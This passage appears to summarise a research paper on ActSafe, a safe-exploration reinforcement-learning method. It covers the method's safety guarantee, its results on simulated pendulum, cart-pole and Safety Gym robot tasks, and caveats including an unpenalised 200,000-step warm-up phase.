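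As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding the safe set in this way. The proof requires at least one safe policy to start from, known costs, and effects that change smoothly from one state to the next. The agent may be unable to reach a safe policy on the far side of an unsafe region. The guarantee covers the average cost of each policy, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

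In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that did not account for the model's uncertainty did incur them. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than the unsafe methods achieved.

Another simulation compared it with uniformly random exploration on a harder version of the cart task, in which rewards were rare. The random agent violated the safety limit. It also learned a worse model because it didn't seek out what the model predicted poorly.

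For robots that navigate by camera in Safety Gym, As and colleagues replaced the exact method with neural networks, to which the proof doesn't directly apply. ActSafe broke the limits much less than competing methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. But every method in this comparison first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this phase to a supervised setting and note that it made up less than 5% of all the data. At the sampling rate of the four-legged robot in *A Walk in the Park*, 200,000 steps would take nearly three hours, and somebody would have to keep the robot and the people around it safe by other means.
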